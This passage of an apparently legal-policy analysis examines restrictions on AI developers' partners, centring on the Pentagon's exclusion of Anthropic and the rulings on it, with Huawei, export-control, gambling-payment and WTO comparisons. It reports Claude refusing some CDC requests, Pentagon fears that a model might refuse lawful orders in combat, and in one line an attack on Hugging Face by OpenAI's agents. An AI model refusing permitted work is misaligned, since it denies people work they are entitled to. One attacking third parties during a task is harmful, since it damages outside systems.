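Neither statute covers a contractor's unrelated business. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude to design parts for a military drone and to answer airline customers' questions. The formal orders bar the first use but not the second. It is harder to separate work that serves both businesses, such as code the company might use in both airliners and drones. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

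### Why the Pentagon wanted more than a new supplier

The Pentagon argued that it cannot depend on software if the maker decides in advance which lawful missions the software will perform. A model that refuses an instruction in combat could lead to deaths, and testing may not reveal every refusal beforehand. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but Michael saw the proposal as giving a private company a role in approving military operations.

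The government also cited two incidents. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic replied that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that the company had helped fix the problem. Amodei had also assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

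If the Pentagon had only cancelled Anthropic's own contract, other companies could still have used Claude in systems they build for the military. Ordinary debarment rules bar contractors from giving an excluded company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, but they exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include Claude. The Pentagon could have banned Claude through the terms of each contract, without calling Anthropic a security risk.

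Michael made a broader argument on CNBC in November, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that many Pentagon suppliers develop weapons and that Anthropic's terms stop them from using Claude for that work. The restriction he described goes well beyond the two limits in the negotiations. His description may be accurate for contractors that buy the commercial version, which has stricter terms than the military one.

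### The California ruling

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the social media posts and the section 3252 designation before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Lin temporarily blocked both in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity. It argued that the post therefore had no legal effect and the court had nothing to review. Lin disagreed because the head of the department had issued an unqualified command and contractors had good reason to obey it. The Pentagon could also have enforced it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Lin reasoned that if an agency could avoid review by admitting that it lacked authority, courts could not stop officials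 from exceeding their powers.

Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. She read the statute as aimed at hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version first. By then the government relied mainly on the fear that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but many software suppliers could do the same.

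The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It had not told Congress which less intrusive measures it had considered. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

#### Due process and free speech

On due process, Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The Fifth Amendment therefore required notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter was urgent. She saw no urgency, since the Pentagon decided when to install new models. Given notice, Anthropic might also have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation. Lin relied on Hesai v. Department of Defense, an August 2026 decision in which the D.C. Circuit required similar notice before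 the Pentagon labelled a company a "Chinese military company".

On the First Amendment, the government argued that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin rejected this because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and the Pentagon had given the company a high security clearance in that time. Officials did not raise a supply-chain risk until after the dispute became public, and both posts attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government said the continuing talks showed that Anthropic's speech was not the problem. Lin concluded instead that the Pentagon was willing to do business with Anthropic once it had publicly punished the company.

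Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts. She objected to a punishment that extended to other agencies and to private business unrelated to the military.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 order while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict. On September 25 they upheld the order, two to one.

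Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority relied on the word "manipulate", which does not always imply malice. In the majority's view, Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks. The two judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which has a narrower definition.

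Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, a supplier that openly and honestly enforces its own limits does not pose this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The text gives her reading some support, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase in line with the specific words before it. But the list also includes extracting data, which a supplier can do without malice.

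The two courts also drew different conclusions from similar evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. The majority saw the health agency's problem and Anthropic's questions about a military operation as grounds for concern. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could change an installed model, but the majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

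The majority also rejected Anthropic's due process and First Amendment claims. Its view of the evidence helps explain the First Amendment ruling. If Claude's built-in limits were a reasonable ground for exclusion, the Pentagon could have excluded a supplier that had the same limits but had never criticised the department. But this does not address Lin's evidence that officials were angry about the criticism itself.

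The ruling could affect many other developers, because nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, a misuse filter that a state regulator would welcome could also count as manipulation. The government can reply that officials must still show a need to exclude the supplier, and that a refusal to help make nerve gas threatens no lawful mission. But Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

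### The position in December 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20, and no decision had emerged by early December.

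For now, contractors cannot use Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon. They can use Claude in work for other customers, host it, and sell services to Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from buying Claude, and Lin found that Trump's instruction to those agencies was unconstitutional retaliation. The government appealed her temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

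### How Congress restricted contractors' use of Huawei equipment

Congress has already imposed a restriction that extends to contractors' private business. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 covers equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE and, for certain security uses, from three makers of radios and cameras. It bars federal agencies from buying the equipment and, since August 2020, from contracting with any company that uses it as a substantial or essential part of any system.

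The second part applies even if the contractor uses the equipment only in work for private customers. A company that sells boots to the army can lose its federal contracts because its civilian warehouse depends on Huawei routers. Congress gave contractors two years to prepare, made exceptions for some network connections and allowed temporary waivers. Hegseth's post took effect immediately and had no exceptions for contractors.

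Section 889 is also narrower than the post because it restricts what contractors use, not whom they trade with. A similar law aimed at Anthropic would stop Amazon from using Claude in its own operations but might not stop it from renting servers to Anthropic. Whether a company that hosts Claude for others also "uses" it would depend on the law's wording.

| | Hegseth's post | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Section 889, second part |
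|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Anthropic | Supplier through which an "adversary" may subvert a system | Supplier of technology that "any person" may manipulate | Equipment from listed Chinese companies |
| What contractors must avoid | All business with Anthropic | Supplying the excluded products for national-security systems | Using the excluded products in the agency's work | Substantial use of the equipment, even in private work |
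| Result in court | Unlawful | Anthropic's designation unlawful | Anthropic's exclusion upheld, rehearing request pending | Upheld |

Huawei challenged section 889 in a federal court in Texas. It argued mainly that the section was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without a trial. In Huawei v. United States (2020), the court ruled that Congress had acted to protect federal networks and information, not to punish Huawei. The company had no constitutional right to federal business and could still sell to private customers. The court also rejected Huawei's claims that Congress had denied it due process and exercised powers that belong to the courts and the executive branch.

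### What an official can do without Congress

The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, as the Supreme Court held in Perkins v. Lukens Steel (1940). The Procurement Act of 1949 also lets the president set policies for economical and efficient federal purchasing. In AFL-CIO v. Kahn (1979), the D.C. Circuit relied on that act to uphold President Carter's order denying large contracts to companies that broke his wage and price guidelines. The guidelines applied to the whole company, but the court found a close enough link between them and lower government costs.

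The same court set a limit in Chamber of Commerce v. Reich (1996). President Clinton had tried by executive order to deny contracts to companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The court struck down the order because federal labour law allowed such replacements, and the president was using purchasing to regulate employers. An executive order barring contractors from all business with Anthropic would face a similar objection. The president could perhaps argue that keeping Claude out of military software makes that software more dependable, but Amazon's work for a private hospital has little to do with the cost or quality of what the Pentagon buys.

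Congress could solve the problem of authority by passing a law like section 889 that named Anthropic. It would not have to give the company a hearing first, although an official singling out one American business normally must. But Congress, unlike officials, is subject to the ban on bills of attainder. In United States v. Lovett (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three federal employees whom Congress considered subversive. Anthropic would rely on that case, and on the First Amendment, if lawmakers described the exclusion as punishment for the company's views.

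A law based on conduct would be easier to defend. Congress could, for example, bar agencies from contracting with any company that buys access to a frontier model from a host without misuse filters and logs. Such a law would not name any company, and a host could qualify by changing its practices. It could affect the foreign host in the running example only if some of that host's customers wanted federal contracts.

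## What the cases share, and whether the choice of partners should be restricted

Most of the nine cases restrict somebody's choice of partner, but none simply bars frontier developers from licensing models to unregulated hosts.

| Case | Who has duties | Partner affected | Form | Legal ground | Main penalty | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | Developers | Auditors, in Illinois only | Reports and safety frameworks | State statutes | $1 million; up to $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | California only; the others from January 2027 |
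| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Developer, affiliates and knowing helpers | Hosts and resellers that help a defiant developer | Temporary ban or conditions | Bill in Congress | $10 million a day | No |
| Cloud reseller rule | US cloud companies | Foreign resellers | Identity checks, with cut-off for refusal | Emergency powers act (IEEPA) | $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction | No; proposed in 2024 |
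| Export licences for models | Developers | Foreign hosts (2025 rule); all foreign users (2026 letters) | Licence | 2018 export-control act | $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction | No; rule rescinded, letters lifted |
| Remote-access chip rule | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Data centres and their Chinese-owned customers | Licence | 2018 export-control act | As above, plus loss of future chips | Yes |
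| EU rules | Banks; importers and distributors | Technology suppliers; foreign makers of AI products | Contract terms; product checks | DORA; AI Act | For importers, €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | DORA yes; importer duties from December 2027 |
| Chinese rules | Public AI services; model exporters | Foreign models; foreign hosts | Filing; export licence | 2023 Measures; technology-export regulations | Blocking of foreign services; for unlicensed exports, up to five times the illegal income | Measures yes; new licences proposed |
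| Developers' own terms | Customers, clouds and resellers | Chinese-controlled companies; unapproved resellers | Ban or prior approval | Contract | Loss of access | Yes |
| Pentagon exclusion | Defence contractors | Anthropic | Ban on use in Pentagon work | Section 4713 | Loss of contracts | Yes; rehearing request pending |

Every restriction on a foreign partner in the table comes from a national government, the EU or a private contract. American states have markets large enough to influence hosts everywhere, but a state that singled out foreign hosts would conflict with federal power over foreign commerce and foreign policy. National governments have that power but have mostly used it for purposes unrelated to how a host runs a model. The chip rule concerns military competition, DORA concerns financial stability, and the Pentagon wanted software that follows its orders. None of these measures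 would make a host lose a partner for turning off its misuse filter. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, since an emergency order under it could depend on safeguards.

Restrictions based on an explicit statute have lasted longer. The ban on contractors' use of Huawei equipment, which Congress wrote, survived in court, while the ban on all business with Anthropic had no statutory basis and failed. But some restrictions took effect at once despite weak or doubtful authority. National Law Review gives another example. In April 2025, a private letter required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and the government reversed its position three months later without publishing any document. Companies obey such orders because they cannot wait for a court. An explicit statute would at least let them read the conditions before they sign a contract.

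Conditions are more common than flat bans, but they require the regulated company to know much more about its partner. Officials have tried two ways to reduce that work. The first is in the chip rule, which says a supplier must treat a data centre's failure to answer questions as a warning sign. The second is a list of approved partners. Holland & Knight report that advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. A supplier can check such a list in minutes, though officials must first examine every company on it.

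### When a gatekeeper can prevent harm

Some companies can prevent another's misconduct by withholding a product or service. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make such companies liable, even though they neither commit the misconduct nor are its main beneficiaries. Accountants whose clients commit fraud are a standard example. He considered gatekeeper liability likely to work under four conditions:

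- the misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it
- the gatekeeper has too little private incentive to prevent it
- the gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers the wrongdoer
- legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost

Foreign and domestic hosts differ mainly in whether the US can penalize them for wrongdoing. The strongest argument for restricting developers' choice of partners is that foreign hosts are beyond the reach of US law. That argument doesn't apply to a host in Virginia, because Congress could regulate it directly.

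Developers have more reason to act against misuse when it harms them. They already pursue resellers whose customers copy their models, because copying creates competitors. If a host's customer uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer may get some bad publicity but still collects its fee. A legal duty would change developers' behaviour most in cases like this, where the victims are not party to the contract.

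The condition about alternatives is the hardest to meet. According to National Law Review, US government evaluators found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best models. This and a similar finding on GLM 5.2 suggest that refusing to supply a host delays it by only several months. That delay matters little for a model that is no better than one the host can download, but it could matter a great deal for a model that is unusually good at hacking. Overall scores may also hide a wider gap in that ability.

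A developer's ability to detect misuse depends on who runs the model. Kraakman compared some gatekeepers to bouncers, who decide whom to let in, and others to chaperones, who stay and can intervene later. A developer that hands over its weights can act only as a bouncer. If the host turns off the filter six months later, the developer can no longer withhold the weights. A developer that operates the model on the host's machines can act as a chaperone, because it sees the requests and can stop the service. A law could therefore let developers operate a new model on almost any host's machines but set strict conditions for handing over the weights.

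Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes a modern form of this strategy, in which the law requires companies to reserve the right to inspect their partners and punish violations. He considers it promising for regulators with few resources but warns that poor design could create unaccountable private power. This risk applies to AI because developers and hosts often compete. A developer that wanted to stop supplying a competitor could cite safety, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether safety or competition was the real motive, as the Cursor dispute showed.

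Supporters of a restriction also fear that developers will outsource regulated activity to escape their duties. The cases provide good evidence that buyers reorganize around restrictions, as Chinese companies did when they rented chips in Southeast Asia, but there is little evidence that developers choose hosts to avoid safety laws. Developers seem to choose them mostly to reach customers who already use a particular cloud or need a local supplier. Whatever the developer's motive, the regulator loses information when the logs are with a host that has no duty to report.

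### What happened when payment firms had to block bets

The United States used the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 to try to reach foreign websites through domestic companies. Stop Predatory Gambling's *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006* (2012) describes the main purpose of the payment rules as reaching offshore operators "who cannot otherwise be touched by the law"; prosecutors could already deal with domestic operators.

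The U.S. Congress (2006) forbade gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets. It also told the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to require payment systems to identify and block those payments. It let payment companies choose among methods where practical, and required exemptions where regulators found that blocking was not reasonably practical.

Regulators considered giving banks a list of unlawful gambling businesses but decided it would not be practical, efficient or effective. According to the Congressional Research Service, they instead relied on banks to find out what their commercial customers did and to prohibit unlawful gambling payments in customer agreements. This resembles a conditional restriction on hosts in which the contract sets the conditions and most of the checking happens at the start of the relationship.

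The law quickly drove out the operators with the most to lose. PartyGaming, a leading online poker company with shares listed in London, stopped taking American players' money as soon as the act became law. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were privately owned, stayed and gained customers. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged their founders and others with offences including bank fraud. The prosecutors alleged that the companies had disguised gambling payments as purchases of goods such as golf balls, and persuaded a few small, struggling banks to process payments in return for investments and fees.

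A restriction on hosts could have the same effect. Hosts with large parent companies would comply or leave, and some of their customers might move to hosts that lie about their safeguards or use an account in another company's name. The poker companies needed only a few willing banks, and a reckless host might need only one willing supplier, or none if it used open weights. Still, the payments law made offshore gambling harder to run and left a financial trail that prosecutors could follow. But payment firms had an advantage over most developers, because every payment passed through them even if its label was false, while a developer sees no requests to a model that the host runs alone.

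The act also encouraged firms to block too much, because it protects a payment company from liability for blocking a transaction that it reasonably believes is unlawful. After New Jersey legalised online gambling in 2013, many banks still declined residents' lawful card payments. A law on hosts would create the same bias if it protected developers only when they refused a partner. To correct this, the law could also protect a developer that supplied a host after reasonable checks, and let a rejected host ask for a review.

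### How well the objections hold up

Critics are right that developers often cannot see what their hosts do, but this depends partly on what developers can negotiate, as the changing terms on Amazon Bedrock showed. If the law required every developer to obtain safety reports from the host or an auditor, developers would have a stronger bargaining position.

The evidence that companies drop lawful partners is stronger. Banks have dropped whole groups of customers, and businesses began to reconsider Claude before the Pentagon issued its formal orders. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that contractors need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. This rule is sensible because it gives each company a clear date and instruction, but it had little chance of reassuring businesses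 after the defence secretary had announced something much broader.

A government can also use a partner restriction to penalise a company for its safeguards. In October 2026, 17 former national security officials, including former intelligence director Avril Haines, asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the Anthropic ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes them as arguing that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to exclusion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off the government for not paying its bills might now be a supply-chain risk. A statute on hosts could reduce this danger by defining the required safeguards and forbidding officials to penalise a company for having them.

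Restricting the choice of partners could plausibly concentrate the market, but the cases do not measure this effect. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 63 per cent of the world cloud market in mid-2025, before most of these restrictions existed. Fixed compliance costs could increase that share. An annual audit costing $500,000 would take 10 per cent of the revenue of a host that earns $5 million, but 0.01 per cent for one that earns $5 billion. The chip rule's exemption for American-owned data centres gives large US companies a more direct advantage.

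#### Will foreign customers switch?

Many developers outside China already build on Chinese models, so the threat that customers will leave is credible. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and form the base of about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

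These figures support the conclusion that many customers have the skills and software to switch models if they lose access, but they do not show that American restrictions caused the change. Chinese models are often cheaper and customers can modify them, which would attract users even without the restrictions. Download counts also include experiments that never become products. Chinese models have a 61 per cent share on OpenRouter, but that service is designed to make switching easy, and the figure excludes companies that buy directly from American developers.

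Hosts that American developers cannot supply have few other sources of frontier models outside China. National Law Review puts the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power used for frontier development at roughly 90 per cent. If both governments required similar safeguards before a host could receive weights, a careless host would have far fewer sources of new closed models. But the Chinese draft contains no such condition and makes open releases easy.

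Restrictions on China may also make that kind of cooperation less likely. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that China has less reason to accept limits on AI development if it expects the United States to deny it chips permanently. It proposes giving China equal access to chips if both countries agree to slow frontier development, and accepts that controls can provide leverage before such a deal. On that view, a temporary restriction with published terms for ending it would be more useful than a permanent ban.

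### Trade law and online gambling

A rule that keeps foreign hosts out of a domestic market could breach trade commitments. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, which had a large online betting industry, brought a World Trade Organization (WTO) case against American restrictions on remote gambling. The United States had opened its market to foreign "recreational services" in the 1994 General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), and the WTO's judges ruled that this included gambling.

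In April 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that Antigua could not challenge the alleged American "total prohibition" as a whole, and examined three federal laws instead. It found that they breached Article XVI of GATS. That article forbids certain limits on the number of suppliers or the quantity of services in a sector that a country has opened, and a complete ban amounts to a limit of zero. Ortino, in *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, notes that the Appellate Body apparently extended the article to measures with the same effect as an express numerical limit.

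The United States relied on an exception for measures necessary to protect public morals or public order. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary and rejected the lower panel's view that the United States should first have consulted Antigua. But the exception does not allow arbitrary discrimination, and the United States lost on that point. Another federal law appeared to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take remote bets on horse races, and the United States failed to show otherwise. The 2006 payments law did not solve the problem, because it required regulators to ensure that their rules did not block bets allowed under the horse-racing law.

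The United States did not change its laws to comply. In 2007 an arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend obligations to the United States worth up to $21 million a year, including protection of American intellectual property. Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion. A large country can therefore afford to lose such a case to a small one, but losing one to the EU could cost it much more.

An American ban on foreign hosts without filters would have a similar flaw if American hosts could still turn their filters off. No federal law currently requires those filters, so Congress would need to require them of domestic hosts before it could convincingly demand them of foreign ones. The EU would have to do the same. Equal treatment would also show that the law was meant to improve safety, not to protect local cloud companies.

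Article XVI matters less if the foreign host serves only customers in its own country, since the article concerns services sold into the restricting country's market. The WTO's rules on goods prohibit most export bans, but its members have never settled whether software delivered online is a good. Chips are clearly goods, and China began a WTO dispute over American chip controls in 2022. The United States relies on an exception for essential security and rejects any WTO review of that claim. A losing government can also stall a case by appealing, because the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since 2019.

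### Laws that forbid a company to obey a foreign ban

A country can respond to another's restrictions with a blocking statute, which forbids companies to comply with specified foreign laws. Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* (2022) describes the EU version, Regulation 2271/96. The regulation's annex lists American sanctions laws concerning Cuba and Iran, and Article 5 prohibits European companies from complying with them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously harm the company.

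The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted the regulation in Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland (2021). Telekom had cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the bank's Hamburg branch after the United States restored sanctions. The court held that a company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying the listed American laws, it must prove that it had another reason. A national court must also weigh the company's likely losses before forcing it to continue the contract.

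Mondaq's *Locked-In by the EU Blocking Ordinance* concludes that the judgment materially restricts companies' right to end contracts. Steptoe's *First Court of Justice Judgment to Interpret EU Blocking Statute* considers the judgment more nuanced than the opinion of the court's adviser. The two assessments are compatible because the court made termination riskier but left it possible for a company that faced severe American penalties.

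The annex lists no AI law or chip control, so a host in Munich can refuse a Chinese-owned customer today without breaking the regulation. If the EU added the November chip rule to the annex, the host might have to choose between facing a European penalty and losing its supply of American chips. An American developer that refused to supply the Munich host would face less risk, because the regulation mainly binds people and companies in the EU, though the developer's Irish subsidiary could be covered. Blocking statutes therefore threaten flow-down clauses, which depend on foreign companies refusing others, more than they threaten the developer's own refusal.

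China has had its own blocking rules since January 2021. The Commerce Ministry can forbid compliance with foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict Chinese companies' normal dealings with companies in third countries. If the ministry issued such an order against the chip rule, a Chinese customer could sue a Malaysian data centre in a Chinese court for cutting it off. The threat would be serious only if the data centre had assets or business in China.

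### Regulating hosts, developers or neither partner alone

Partner restrictions look most useful where direct regulation fails. The table compares them with the two main alternatives.

| | Host at home | Foreign host with domestic customers | Foreign host without domestic customers | Host of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner restriction | Works through the developer | Works through the developer | Works through the developer | No effect after release |
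| Duties on hosts | Strong | Depends on assets, blocking or local partners | Little effect | Strong at home, weak abroad |
| Developer liability | Encourages supervision | Encourages supervision | Depends on whether the law covers the harm | Mainly affects the decision to release |

Direct duties are the better choice for domestic hosts. The host has the logs and controls the filter, so officials can question the company that knows what happened. The law should also cover open-weight models, but it would need a different threshold from the American frontier laws, whose computing threshold probably misses every Chinese model released so far. A threshold based on the model's capabilities would fit the risk better, combined with a minimum size for hosts that exempts, for example, a student who runs a model for classmates.

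A government can also apply these duties to foreign hosts that sell to its residents, but it needs a way to enforce them. It could seize local assets, tell domestic companies not to buy from a non-compliant host, or block the service as China does. Blocking websites would undermine open access to information in a country that values it, and users could evade the block. Stopping a developer from sending updates would affect fewer people.

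If the developer stays liable, the regulator does not have to approve each host. The developer can choose between a filter, an audit and operating the model itself, and it will usually know which is cheapest. But the penalty must be large enough to influence which contracts the developer signs. Suppose a host pays $5 million a year for a model, and the developer estimates a 5 per cent chance that careless hosting will lead to a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $50,000, so the developer would probably sign. Damages for a major attack could be much higher, but a small developer might go bankrupt before paying them.

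Reporting duties on developers do not fill this gap. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that even the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. Even a required report can be little more than a date and a short description, without logs, so a developer could satisfy the duty while knowing almost nothing about the host.

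The evidence favours a limited restriction on developers' choice of partners, in addition to direct duties on domestic hosts. It would apply when a developer gives a foreign host a working copy of a closed model with dangerous abilities that open-weight models do not yet have. The host would have to accept audits, keep specified safeguards on and report serious misuse. The restriction would lapse once comparable weights were public, because it would then burden honest hosts without keeping the abilities from others. Officials would have to judge when public weights were comparable, and developers would have a commercial reason to claim this too early.

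The law should also recognise equivalent foreign rules, so that a host already under effective supervision does not need a second set of inspections. EU data-protection law offers a model. The European Commission can find that another country protects personal data adequately, which lets companies send data there without special permission. Without such a finding, a company can still send data by using approved contract terms and checking that the recipient can honour them. A careful AI host in a country without an AI law could similarly qualify through a standard contract and an independent audit.

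But recognition can end suddenly. In Schrems II (2020), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement that more than 5,000 companies had used to receive European data in the United States. The court allowed no transition period. A hospital that depended on a hosted model could not replace it immediately, so a law on AI hosts should give customers time to move when recognition ends, unless continued access is an immediate danger.
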